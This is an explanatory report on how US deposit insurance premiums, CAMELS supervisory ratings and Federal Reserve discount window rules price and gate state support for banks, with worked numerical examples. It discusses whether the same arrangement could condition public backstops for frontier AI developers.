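# Risk-based deposit insurance premiums and supervisory ratings as conditions for state support, and their use as a model for AI developers

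## Why governments put prices and conditions on their support

Most governments insure bank deposits, and central banks lend to banks that run short of cash. Both are backstops, public promises to lend, insure or rescue when private support fails, and they usually come with conditions. In the United States, banks pay for their deposit insurance, and riskier banks pay more. Government examiners also grade every bank, and a bank with a poor grade can lose access to cheap emergency loans and other privileges. Some proposals would apply this arrangement to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. A developer would get public computing power, government contracts or protection from lawsuits only if outside auditors approved its safety practices, or would pay more for the protection if its practices were poor.

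The banking rules grew up around a weakness in the way banks fund themselves, and a single balance sheet is enough to show it.

### Why deposits can run

A bank's balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes. The difference is equity capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses first. For example, a bank that has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and owes its depositors $90 million, has $10 million in equity. If the bank can wait, its borrowers will repay the loans in full. But they repay over years, while depositors can ask for their money on any day, and a buyer who must take over the loans in a hurry will pay only 80 cents on the dollar.

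Depositors now withdraw $50 million. The bank pays the first $10 million from its cash. To raise the other $40 million, it has to sell loans with a face value of $50 million, and the $10 million it loses on the sale is all the equity it had.

| $ million | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0 |
| Loans | 90 | 40 |
| Deposits | 90 | 40 |
| Equity | 10 | 0 |

The remaining depositors have claims of $40 million on loans that would sell for $32 million today. If they all withdraw too, the early ones are paid in full and the last $8 million of claims go unpaid, even though the bank made no bad loans. As *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023), a report by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US deposit insurer, explains, banks pay depositors in order of arrival, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw does best to withdraw before them, even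 if the bank is sound. A run can therefore start just because depositors expect one.

Runs also start because a bank really is insolvent. Panic spreads because depositors at other banks may not be able to tell whether a bank facing a run is insolvent or sound. It also spreads through prices, because one bank's hurried sales push down the value of similar assets at other banks. Borrowers suffer when a bank that knew their business closes. Between the crash of 1929 and the end of 1933, about 9,000 US banks suspended operations, and their depositors lost about $1.3 billion.

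### What insurance and emergency lending do

Deposit insurance removes the reason to withdraw before other depositors do. If the insurer will repay every depositor in full, the imagined bank keeps its loans until the borrowers repay, and the insurer pays nothing. Congress created the FDIC in 1933, with an initial limit of $2,500 per depositor; the limit is now $250,000. The Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay for, and the credit of the US government back the insurance. The FDIC cites the rarity of runs by insured depositors since 1933, and studies of depositors in the United States, Switzerland, Denmark and India, as evidence that the insurance works. But a company that keeps its payroll in one account can easily hold more than $250,000 there, so it still has a reason to run.

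Emergency lending lets a bank raise cash from its assets without selling them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lends to banks against collateral through a standing facility called the discount window. If the imagined bank pledges its loans there and borrows $40 million to meet the withdrawals, it can pay out the $50 million and still own $90 million of loans. It then owes $40 million to the Federal Reserve and $40 million to the depositors who stayed. Its equity is still $10 million because it did not have to sell loans at 80 cents on the dollar.

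From outside, a bank that is short of cash looks much like one that is short of capital. Suppose the loans were worth only $75 million, however long anyone held them. The bank would have been insolvent by $5 million from the start. An emergency loan would let it repay the first $50 million of deposits in full, and collateral would protect the Federal Reserve, so the entire loss would fall on the remaining depositors or their insurer. An emergency lender therefore needs to know a bank's condition before the bank asks for a loan, and a good part of bank supervision serves that need.

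### Moral hazard

Protection also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, the same bank might pay no interest on its deposits, and its owners might have two ways to invest the $90 million. A safe portfolio is certain to return $95 million. A gamble will return either $112 million or $70 million, with equal odds. Its average return is $91 million, which is $4 million less than the safe portfolio's.

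The owners still prefer the gamble. The safe portfolio leaves them $15 million after they repay depositors. The gamble leaves them $32 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, because the law limits their loss to what they put in. That averages $16 million, $1 million more than the safe portfolio. But if the gamble fails, the bank has $80 million to meet $90 million of deposits, and the insurer pays the other $10 million. The owners' extra $1 million comes at an average cost to the insurer of $5 million.

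Uninsured depositors who understood the gamble would ask for $100 million back in the good case to make up for the $80 million they would get in the bad one. That would cut the owners' average to $11 million, so the owners would choose the safe portfolio. Economists call this pressure depositor discipline, and insurance weakens it. Similarly, a bank that can count on emergency lending against its loans has less reason to hold a cash reserve, which earns little.

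The FDIC calls the evidence on whether deposit insurance increases risk-taking mixed. Some of the studies it cites find that it does, others find no such effect, and the answer seems to depend on the quality of a country's supervision and law. Depositor discipline was never very strong either. Watching a bank takes expertise, and the depositors who have it can often spread their money so that insurance covers all of it. In most US bank failures since 1992, the bank that took over the failed one also took on its uninsured deposits, so even large depositors had little cause to expect a loss. When depositors do discipline a bank, they may do it through a run, which comes too late for managers to correct anything. There is a case for government action even without proof that insurance makes bankers reckless, because insured depositors have little reason to watch their bank and the insurer pays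 if it fails.

### A price and a gate

An insurer can respond in two basic ways. It can charge a price that rises with risk, or it can set up a gate, meaning a rule that grants support, refuses it or worsens its terms according to a rating, test result or audit.

Start with the price. If the insurer makes the owners pay $5 million from their own pockets for choosing the gamble, their average falls from $16 million to $11 million and they choose the safe portfolio. Any surcharge above $1 million would in fact have changed their minds. A surcharge of $2 million, though, would leave the insurer losing money on any bank that gambled anyway. Deterring risk and paying for it are separate jobs, and the premium that does one may be too small for the other. (What US banks actually pay depends on a formula with many more inputs.)

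With a gate, the insurer would refuse to cover a bank that holds the gamble. The owners would then face uninsured depositors demanding their $100 million, and the average would again be $11 million. In this simple case, the two instruments deter equally well.

In other cases, prices and conditions work differently. To set a price, the government must estimate how much risk each bank carries. To apply a condition, it only has to decide whether the bank meets it, although a mistake about a bank near the threshold has serious consequences. A price gives every bank some reason to be safer, while a condition gives a strong reason to banks near the threshold and hardly any to those well clear of it. In a crisis, the most important difference is that a bank paying a higher price keeps its protection, while a bank that fails a condition loses it when it is weakest, and the refusal may itself set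 off a run. Officials know this and may be afraid to refuse support. Partly for that reason, failing many of these conditions changes the terms of support without ending it. At the discount window, for example, weaker banks can generally still borrow, but at a higher rate and under closer monitoring.

### Bank examination and the CAMELS rating

Either instrument needs a measure of risk, and published accounts supply only part of one. US agencies therefore send examiners into banks to read loan files, question managers and test controls. The examiners put their conclusions into a grade known as the CAMELS rating, after its six components:

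- capital adequacy: whether equity is large enough for the risks the bank runs
- asset quality: chiefly, whether borrowers are likely to repay
- management: how well directors and managers run the bank and control its risks
- earnings: whether profits can support the bank and add to its capital
- liquidity: whether the bank can meet withdrawals without selling at a loss
- sensitivity to market risk: for most banks, exposure to changes in interest rates

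Each component gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the bank gets a composite grade on the same scale. The Federal Reserve's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) defines the composite grades roughly as follows.

| Composite | Condition of the bank | Supervisors' response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect | Routine |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses | Informal and limited |
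| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses; failure unlikely | Closer than normal, perhaps with enforcement action |
| 4 | Unsafe practices or conditions; failure a distinct possibility | Close, usually with formal enforcement action |
| 5 | Critically deficient; failure highly probable | Constant; the bank needs outside help at once |

Banks rated 4 or 5 are also defined as posing a risk to the deposit insurance fund, so the scale takes the insurer's exposure into account. Examiners may weigh one component more heavily than another when they set the composite rating, rather than averaging them, and under the 1996 text they are to give management special consideration. They also don't expect the same documentation from every bank, and a small bank with simple business can earn a 1 without elaborate risk systems. This wide discretion lets the rating reflect things that no ratio captures, but it also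 makes the rating harder for a bank to predict or contest.

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the US agencies that supervise banks and credit unions, adopted the system on November 13, 1979, with five components and the name CAMEL. The agencies added a sixth component, sensitivity to market risk, in December 1996, for examinations beginning in 1997. That version is still in use. The FFIEC (2026) announced a revision on December 4, 2026, but the agencies have not yet adopted it.

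A bank's directors and senior managers learn its rating, but the public does not, and with few exceptions the law forbids the bank to disclose it. Four agencies reminded banks of this in the OCC's *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005), after learning that some private insurers were asking for the rating before selling liability cover for directors and officers. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) The balance sheet above suggests one reason for secrecy, since news of a 4 rating could cause a run on a bank that might otherwise have recovered. But secrecy also prevents depositors and investors from acting on the rating, so any force it has must come from the government's own use of it.

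An FFIEC notice in the Federal Register (2026), citing 2021 work by Bergin and Stiroh, describes supervisory ratings as a way to communicate supervisors' views, a trigger for legal restrictions and a general incentive. For example, a banking company with "well managed" status, which depends partly on its composite and management grades, can expand in certain ways without asking regulators first. Supervisors also run stress tests on large banks, estimating their losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe recession.

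### The same question for AI developers

The support at issue for AI developers includes public computing power, federal land for data centers, government contracts, loans and loan guarantees, and legal protection such as a cap on liability. At a *Wall Street Journal* event in November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" for the debt that pays for AI chips. She said a guarantee would lower the cost of financing and raise the amount a company could borrow against its equity. OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of chips and data centers, according to Duffy's CNN article *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*. Friar soon wrote that the company was not seeking a backstop, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, ruled out any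 federal bailout and said that if one developer failed, others would take its place.

Those denials did not rule out moral hazard, because an expected rescue can cause it as well as a promised one. Three weeks earlier, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman had said that once something is big enough the federal government becomes "kind of the insurer of last resort", as in past financial crises, but that he did not want it writing AI companies' insurance policies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), suspected OpenAI of tying itself so closely to the economy that the government would have to step in. She interpreted the company's requests rather broadly. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, had asked the White House to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI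 data centers, but the loans and guarantees in his letter were for power lines and for manufacturers of equipment such as transformers.

Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejected the comparison with banks altogether, arguing that failure is normal in the technology industry. He has a point about runs, since an AI developer has no depositors who can all demand their money at once. The policy writer Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, adds that other firms could take over much of a failed developer's computing capacity. But Leicht also argues that a developer gains from merely seeming too big to fail, because investors who expect a rescue will lend more readily. This is the same moral hazard that banks have, but AI developers have no risk-based premiums or supervisory examinations to limit it.

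## How a bank's deposit insurance premium is calculated

A US bank's premium, which the rules call an assessment, is a rate multiplied by a base. The rate depends on how risky the FDIC judges the bank to be, and the base depends on the bank's size. For almost sixty years the FDIC charged every bank the same rate. The formulas it has used since then are good evidence of which risks the government chose to charge for and how much it was willing to charge, but not of whether the charges made banks safer.

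### From a flat rate to nine groups

The original rate was about 8.3 cents a year per $100 of deposits, or 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The bank in the earlier example, with $90 million of deposits, would have paid about $75,000 a year whether its owners chose the safe portfolio or the gamble. From 1950 the FDIC gave rebates that usually lowered what banks actually paid below the original rate, but it ended them in the 1980s, when bank failures reduced the Deposit Insurance Fund.

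Congress raised premiums in 1989 and told the FDIC to study charging riskier banks more. The FDIC endorsed the idea in December 1990, arguing that under a flat rate, safe banks paid for the losses of risky ones and a bank saved nothing by being careful. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 then required risk-based premiums.

*A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that followed in 1993. The FDIC sorted banks into three groups by capital and three by their examiners' CAMELS ratings, which made nine combinations, each with a premium rate. To be in the best capital group, "well capitalized", a bank needed capital of at least 5 percent of its assets and had to pass two further tests that gave more weight to risky assets.

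Some commenters on the plan wanted the FDIC to use only objective figures. It refused, because examiners learn more about a bank's risks than its financial reports contain. But it didn't want to depend on examiners alone, because with objective figures included, a weak bank that raised more capital could get a lower premium at once, without waiting for its next examination.

| Capital | CAMELS rating | Rate 1993–95 (basis points) | Rate 1996–2006 (basis points) | Failed within five years |
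|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 1 or 2 | 23 | 0 | 0.77% |
| Well capitalized | 3 | 26 | 3 | 2.67% |
| Well capitalized | 4 or 5 | 29 | 17 | 6.78% |
| Adequate | 1 or 2 | 26 | 3 | 2.03% |
| Adequate | 3 | 29 | 10 | 5.51% |
| Adequate | 4 or 5 | 30 | 24 | 14.43% |
| Less than adequate | 1 or 2 | 29 | 10 | 2.30% |
| Less than adequate | 3 | 30 | 24 | 7.10% |
| Less than adequate | 4 or 5 | 31 | 27 | 28.84% |

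The failure rates cover banks observed between 1985 and 2000. For the years before 1993, the FDIC worked out which group each bank would have belonged to.

The groups ranked banks by risk fairly well, but the first set of premiums hardly reflected the differences in risk. Banks in the worst group failed about 37 times as often as banks in the best group but paid only about a third more. A bank with $90 million of deposits would have paid $207,000 a year in the best group and $279,000 in the worst. In the earlier example, it took a surcharge of more than $1 million to deter the owners from gambling. The comparison is harsh because that gamble failed half the time, making it far riskier than ordinary banking, but a difference of $72,000 would still not have deterred much risk-taking.

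The first schedule also charged 29 basis points to well-capitalized banks rated 4 or 5 and to poorly capitalized banks rated 1 or 2, although the badly rated banks failed about three times as often. The later schedule corrected this by charging the badly rated banks 17 basis points and the poorly capitalized banks 10.

The FDIC kept the range so narrow partly because it needed money to rebuild the fund, and most of that money had to come from the best group, which included most banks. It was also afraid of harming banks that were already weak. A private insurer can refuse a risky customer or charge it a ruinous price, but the FDIC was a public body and the only deposit insurer, so a premium high enough to match a weak bank's risk might have caused the failure it was meant to cover.

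### Ten years of free insurance

In 1996 Congress made the problem worse by prohibiting the FDIC from charging premiums to well-capitalized, highly rated banks as long as the reserve ratio (the insurance fund's balance as a share of insured deposits) was at least 1.25 percent. The fund that insured most banks had already reached that level, so roughly 95 percent of insured banks paid no premium for about ten years.

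The nine groups still existed, but most banks' only remaining incentive was to avoid falling out of the best one. A bank could take on considerably more risk without leaving that group, and it could grow without paying premiums. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks had insurance on $262 billion of deposits and had never paid for it. Older banks had built up the fund that protected the new ones.

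Congress lifted the prohibition in February 2006. From 2007 the FDIC charged every bank, and it merged the nine groups into four. It gave older banks one-time credits totaling about $4.7 billion to compensate them for what they had paid in. It also charged banks less than five years old the top rate in the best category, because new banks had failed more often than established ones.

| Risk category from 2007 | Banks in it | Rate in 2007–08 (basis points) | Failed within five years |
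|---|---|---|---|
| I | Well capitalized, rated 1 or 2 | 5 to 7 | 0.51% to 4.57% |
| II | Other banks rated 1 to 3 with at least adequate capital | 10 | 4.82% |
| III | Either undercapitalized or rated 4 or 5, but not both | 28 | 13.09% |
| IV | Undercapitalized and rated 4 or 5 | 43 | 60.60% |

Most banks were still in the first category, so the FDIC needed a way to tell them apart. For small banks, it ran a regression on data from 1984 to 2005, using their CAMELS component grades and five financial ratios to estimate the chance of a downgrade to 3 or worse within a year. It would have preferred to predict failures, but hardly any banks had failed in the preceding years. It also left out the reserves that banks set aside against bad loans, even though these are relevant to risk, because a bank could have cut its premium by setting aside less.

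The failure rates in the table cover banks observed between 2007 and 2012. They are a better test than the earlier rates because the FDIC designed the categories before the crisis. The range for category I runs from the failure rate of the quarter of banks that the formula ranked safest to that of the quarter it ranked riskiest. Banks in the riskiest quarter failed almost as often as those in category II but paid lower premiums.

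Premiums rose more steeply with risk than in 1993, but still much less steeply than the failure rate. Category IV banks failed over 100 times as often as the safest quarter of category I, but paid about nine times as much. The FDIC had again deliberately charged weak banks less than their failures had historically cost.

### Pricing the cost of a failure

An insurer's expected loss depends on how likely a bank is to fail and how much the failure would cost. Until 2009, the FDIC based premiums mostly on the likelihood of failure. That year, it added three adjustments for how a bank funds itself.

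- Long-term unsecured debt lowered the premium by up to 5 basis points. The holders of such debt are paid after depositors, so they absorb losses before the FDIC does.
- Heavy secured borrowing could raise the premium by up to half. Secured lenders can take their collateral before depositors get anything.
- Heavy use of brokered deposits, which a bank obtains through intermediaries, could add up to 10 basis points outside category I.

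The FDIC also changed how it judged large banks in the first category. Since 2007 it had relied on their CAMELS grades and private agencies' credit ratings, with only small adjustments for other information. According to Garnett and colleagues, these had often changed too slowly when large banks declined. The FDIC added the financial ratios it already used for small banks, because banks report those every quarter.

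The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, made a larger change. It switched the base for the premium from a bank's domestic deposits to its total assets minus tangible equity, which is roughly the owners' stake without items such as goodwill. Suppose two banks each have $100 million of assets and $10 million of tangible equity. One owes $90 million to depositors, while the other owes $50 million to depositors and $40 million to secured lenders. On the old base, the second bank would have paid premiums on only $50 million, even though the secured lenders would be repaid first if it failed. On the new base, both banks pay on $90 million. The premium is therefore charged on more than the deposits that the FDIC insures, and a bank can no longer reduce it by replacing deposits with other borrowing.

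### The formula for small banks

The FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) replaced the risk categories for established small banks, those with less than $10 billion of assets and at least five years of insurance. By then the agency had data on hundreds of recent failures, so it could estimate the risk of failure directly instead of the chance of a downgrade. The statistical model in the FDIC's *Appendix A to Subpart A of Part 327* estimates the probability that a bank will fail within three years.

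The FDIC calculates the premium from seven financial ratios and a weighted average of the six CAMELS component grades. The ratios cover capital, profits, overdue loans, foreclosed property, brokered deposits, growth over the past year and the mix of loans. For the loan mix, the FDIC multiplies the share of assets in each kind of loan by the historical rate at which banks have written off such loans. A bank with a lot of construction lending pays more than one with mostly home mortgages, even if every borrower is paying on time.

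The composite rating that examiners give a bank sets a minimum and a maximum for its rate, whatever the formula produces. Under the schedule in force since January 2023, banks rated 1 or 2 pay between 5 and 18 basis points, banks rated 3 pay between 8 and 32, and banks rated 4 or 5 pay between 18 and 32. If a bank's ratios give it a rate of 10 basis points and examiners then lower its composite rating from 2 to 4, its rate rises to at least 18 from the day the rating changes.

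### The scorecard for large banks

A model based on past failures is less useful for large banks because few of them fail. The FDIC's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing* (2011) introduced a scorecard instead, which the FDIC still uses to set their premiums. Under *Assessment pricing methods*, the regulation that contains the scorecard, the FDIC first gives each large bank a three-part performance score between 0 and 100, where a higher number means more risk.

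The CAMELS grades count for 30 percent. The FDIC takes a weighted average of the six grades, with 25 percent each for capital and management, 20 percent for asset quality and 10 percent for each of the others. It then turns that average, C, into a score using a formula from the FDIC rules:

CAMELS score = 25 + (20/3) × (C² − 1)

An average grade of 1 gives a score of 25, a 2 gives 45 and a 3 gives about 78. Any average of 3.5 or worse gives 100. Because the formula squares the average, worsening from 2 to 3 raises a bank's score more than worsening from 1 to 2.

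The bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets counts for 50 percent. The FDIC measures this by combining the leverage ratio (capital relative to assets), core earnings, the concentration of risky assets and the amount of troubled lending. Troubled lending includes loans that examiners have marked as weak, so examiners influence the premium beyond the 30 percent weight given to CAMELS grades.

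The remaining 20 percent is for the ability to withstand a loss of funding. It depends on how much of the bank's funding comes from stable deposits and how many liquid assets the bank holds. These last two parts use ratios from the bank's current balance sheet, not a stress test of the kind that supervisors run on the largest banks. For each ratio, the FDIC sets a low and a high cutoff and scores the bank by where it falls between them.

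The FDIC then adjusts the performance score for how much a failure would cost. Under the FDIC's *Appendix D to Subpart A of Part 327*, it assumes that uninsured depositors and other unsecured creditors withdraw money while insured deposits grow. It shrinks the bank's assets to match, writes them down until capital is only 2 percent of assets, and applies standard loss rates to what is left. It then multiplies the performance score by the resulting loss severity factor, which is between 0.8 and 1.2.

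The product is the total score, which cannot go below 30 or above 90. A bank with a score of 30 pays the minimum rate and a bank with 90 pays the maximum, currently 5 and 32 basis points. Between them the rate follows a cubic curve:

Rate = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × [1.4245 × (score/100)³ − 0.0385]

The two constants make the bracket equal 0 at a score of 30 and 1 at a score of 90. Because the score is cubed, each extra point adds more to the premium than the one before.

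Banks in the largest groups, which the rules call highly complex, have their own version of the scorecard. It keeps the same weights for the three main parts but adds measures of trading risk and short-term borrowing.

### A worked example

For example, a hypothetical bank might have a premium base of $50 billion, an average CAMELS grade of 2, and stress scores of 55 for its assets and 45 for its funding.

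| Part of the score | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELS grades | 45 | 30% | 13.5 |
| Losses on assets | 55 | 50% | 27.5 |
| Loss of funding | 45 | 20% | 9.0 |
| Performance score | | | 50.0 |

If the loss severity factor is 1, the total score is also 50. The bracket in the formula is then about 0.14. Multiplying that by the 27 basis points between the minimum and maximum rates gives about 3.8. Adding this to the minimum rate, the bank pays 8.8 basis points, or $44 million a year.

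If examiners lower all six grades from 2 to 3, the bank's CAMELS score rises from 45 to 78.3, which raises its total score by 10 points after weighting, to 60. Its rate is then 12.3 basis points, and it pays $61 million a year. That is about $17.5 million more than before the downgrade, although its accounts have not changed.

The same downgrade costs more at a bank whose failure would be expensive.

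| Loss severity factor | Rate with average grade 2 | Rate with average grade 3 | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 basis points | 8.2 basis points | $9 million |
| 1.0 | 8.8 basis points | 12.3 basis points | $17.5 million |
| 1.2 | 12.3 basis points | 18.3 basis points | $30 million |

A bank of this size might have $55 billion of assets. If it earned 1 percent on them, its yearly profit would be $550 million, and the $17.5 million cost of the downgrade would be about 3 percent of that. The managers would notice, but they might not give up a profitable line of business to avoid it. A smaller downgrade would matter very little. If only the management grade falls from 2 to 3, the average grade becomes 2.25 and the bank pays about $3.2 million more.

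The FDIC can also add or subtract up to 15 points for risks that the scorecard misses. For the bank in the example, adding 15 points would raise the bill by about $29 million. The agency has used this power sparingly. The FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Total Score Adjustments* lists no more than five adjustments in force in any quarter from the scorecard's start in 2011 to early 2015, and no increase of more than 5 points. Before it raises a score this way, the FDIC must normally give the bank its reasons and a chance to respond.

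### Why rates go up and down for everyone

The scorecard determines how much more a risky bank pays than a safe one. The general level of premiums depends mostly on how much money the fund needs, which can change even when no bank has become riskier. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people deposited so much extra money that the reserve ratio fell below its legal minimum, now 1.35 percent. The FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* therefore raised every bank's rate by 2 basis points from January 2023. According to a staff memo by the FDIC (2022), the higher rates would last until the ratio reached 2 percent, unless the board decided otherwise.

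The law allows for this mixture of aims by requiring the FDIC to consider the fund's expenses and the effect of premiums on banks' capital and earnings, as well as each bank's risk. The FDIC was never supposed to charge simply what the insurance is worth, which economists calculate by treating the guarantee as a financial option.

By early 2026 the ratio was back up to 1.43 percent, partly because of higher premiums and a special charge to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors in 2023. The FDIC decided that banks could pay less.

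### The 2026 proposal

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board proposed cutting rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones. Small banks would then pay between 3 and 30 basis points. Summers, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, estimates that established community banks' yearly premiums would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion in total. The proposal would also raise the asset threshold between small and large banks from $10 billion to $30 billion, which would move 76 banks from the scorecard to the small-bank formula.

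Large banks could get a further discount of up to 1 basis point, which the FDIC calls a resolution readiness adjustment. Both halves of the discount are voluntary, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) explains the terms.

A bank would earn the first half basis point by passing a test. It would get at least four weeks' notice of the date, then have 48 hours to fill a virtual data room (a secure online store of documents) with everything a buyer would need to bid for the bank if it failed. There would be no partial credit, and the bank would have to repeat the test every three years.

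It would earn the other half by agreeing to give the FDIC temporary access to its systems and its data on deposits and loans. This discount would start soon after the bank signed up, although the FDIC expects to need four years to cover all the banks. A bank that took the discount and then refused access would have to repay it.

The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) justifies the readiness discount on the grounds that the FDIC expects to lose less when it can sell or run a failed bank quickly. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports an FDIC estimate that all the changes together would save banks $4 billion, about a third of what they now pay in a year. The readiness discount would account for around $1.7 billion of that if every large bank qualified in full.

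The proposal does not seem to be final yet. Comments closed on August 31, and the FDIC had announced no final rule by early December. Its board voted on other matters on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026).

The readiness discount is small, but it would reward a bank for doing something specific that the FDIC can check. Such actions now count mainly through the management grade, which makes up a quarter of the CAMELS average and so only 7.5 percent of the performance score. Most of the scorecard measures a bank's financial condition, such as its capital, earnings and liquid assets, which depends on luck and the economy as well as on what managers do. For the bank in the worked example, the full discount would be worth $5 million a year, more than it would save by raising its management grade from 3 to 2 with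 everything else unchanged.

This makes the discount the closer precedent for AI developers. A safety audit would also look mostly at what a company does, and there is no long record of failures for estimating a developer's risk, like the one the FDIC uses for small banks. But the FDIC knows fairly well what it gets in return for the discount, since a data room that is ready in 48 hours should help it sell a failed bank. It is much harder to say how much a given safety practice reduces the harm from an AI model.

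The discount would also partly replace a mandatory test. On the same day, the board proposed to stop testing such capabilities under its rule on planning for bank failures, which is mandatory for large banks. Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that the FDIC wanted a firmer legal basis, since critics doubt that it had clear authority for that rule. A bank that would do badly in the test could then skip it and pay the ordinary rate, which would leave the FDIC with the least information about the least prepared banks.

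In its comment letter, the Financial Services Forum (2026), which represents the eight largest US banking groups, supports the discount but objects to some of its conditions. It says that letting the FDIC into its members' systems would create security and confidentiality risks. It wants members to get the full basis point for the data rooms they already maintain under a separate planning rule. Under its proposal, regulators would assume that a bank qualified unless they had found a fault in its data room. The bank would then have perhaps six months to fix the fault before losing the discount.

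The security worry is reasonable, and Sullivan & Cromwell note that the FDIC did not discuss it. The request for the full discount is harder to defend. The Forum argues that its members' banks would stay open while their parent companies went through bankruptcy, so the FDIC would never have to take them over. If that is right, the FDIC would gain little from being ready to sell those banks and has little reason to give a discount for it.

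## How ratings and stress tests decide what support a bank can get

A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance but keeps the insurance. But ratings and capital ratios determine whether a bank can get emergency loans or accept some kinds of deposits, and on what terms. Stress tests limit how much large banking companies can pay their shareholders, but they don't determine who can borrow from the Federal Reserve.

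### Borrowing from the discount window

Before a bank can borrow from the Federal Reserve, it has to sign an agreement with one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks and pledge collateral. Pledging loans can be slow because the Reserve Bank generally needs data on each one to value it. The Federal Reserve's *Discount Window* page encourages banks to start well before they expect to need the money. Many banks have pledged assets to a Federal Home Loan Bank, a government-sponsored lender, which must give up its claim before the Federal Reserve can accept those assets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve's Discount Window* (2024), about 3,900 of the country's 4,824 banks had signed up by the end of 2023, but only 1,996 had pledged any collateral.

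The bank's composite CAMELS rating and its capital then determine which of the two main lending programs it can use.

| Composite rating | Capital | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Adequate or better | Primary credit |
| 4 or 5 | Any | Secondary credit |
| Any | Less than adequate | Secondary credit |

The Federal Reserve's *The Primary and Secondary Lending Programs* allows a bank rated 4 to get primary credit, as an exception, if it is adequately capitalized and new information, such as an examination in progress, shows that it has become sound. The exception doesn't cover banks rated 5. A Reserve Bank can also deny primary credit to a bank whose rating would normally qualify if other information suggests that the bank is unsound. No bank has a right to a loan under either program.

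The terms below come mainly from the Federal Reserve's *The Primary and Secondary Credit Programs*.

| | Primary credit | Secondary credit |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, late 2026 | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Length of loan | Overnight to 90 days | Usually overnight |
| Permitted use | Any, including lending the money to other banks | Backup funding or an orderly closure, but not growth |
| Questions asked | Usually only the amount and length | Enough to establish the bank's condition and its reasons |
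| Collateral | Standard deduction from market value | Larger deduction, except on US Treasury and agency securities |

The Federal Reserve bases the interest rates on its target range for overnight loans between banks. Since March 2020 it has set the primary rate at the top of that range, and the secondary rate is half a percentage point higher. It raised the range in September (Federal Reserve, 2026). *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it held the range at 3.75 to 4 percent on October 28.

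How much a bank can borrow depends on what it pledges. Under the Federal Reserve's *Collateral Information*, a small bank can generally borrow 98 percent of the market value of a Treasury bond that matures in five years. It can borrow about 75 percent of the value of an ordinary five-year, fixed-rate commercial property loan, and about 56 percent for a similar construction loan. The Federal Reserve lends less than the collateral is worth to protect itself if it has to sell the collateral.

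### Why the Federal Reserve lends by rating

Until 2003, discount window loans were cheap but hard to get. The main program charged 25 to 50 basis points less than banks charged each other overnight, so a bank could profit by borrowing from the Federal Reserve and lending to other banks. To prevent this, Reserve Banks made each borrower try other lenders first and then explain its need. Banks could not be sure of getting a loan, and they worried that borrowing from the Federal Reserve after asking around the market would make them look weak.

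The 2002 reform, set out in the Federal Register, used price rather than questioning to discourage banks from borrowing. Primary credit would initially cost 100 basis points more than the target overnight rate, so a bank with cheaper alternatives would choose them without pressure from officials.

But a lender that asks no questions needs to know in advance that its borrowers are sound. The twelve Reserve Banks could judge this from ratings and capital ratios, since examiners had already reviewed every bank, and using these criteria would help them treat borrowers alike. They already used the same criteria for daylight credit, the overdrafts that let a bank make payments during the day before incoming money arrives. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors also let them consider other information, because a bank can deteriorate between examinations.

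Some commenters argued that support should depend only on collateral, since the loans were secured. Another wanted banks rated 5 to pay much more or get no credit. The Board chose to charge an extra 50 basis points for secondary credit because it considered weaker banks riskier and thought they might borrow to expand.

In *Revisions to Discount Window Programs*, a staff memo to the Board, Madigan, Reinhart and colleagues (2002) report a professor's objection to this surcharge. The professor argued that collateral already removes almost all the Federal Reserve's risk, so only the effect on banks' behavior could justify a higher rate. This seems right about the Federal Reserve's own losses. But if the borrower is insolvent, uninsured depositors and the FDIC bear the loss, and the surcharge doesn't compensate them because the bank pays it to the Federal Reserve.

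The Federal Reserve has made primary credit much cheaper relative to its target rate since the reform. It cut the margin over that rate from 100 basis points to 50 in August 2007 and to 25 in March 2008. It raised the margin back to 50 in 2010, but in 2020 it set the primary credit rate equal to the top of the target range.

The staff had warned against a narrow margin. Around the start of 2000, when people feared widespread computer failures, the Federal Reserve had offered sound banks loans at 150 basis points above its target rate. Even at that margin, banks borrowed for more than ten days in a row 14 times and for two to ten days 42 times. Madigan and colleagues concluded that a narrow margin would attract routine borrowers and force Reserve Banks to question them again.

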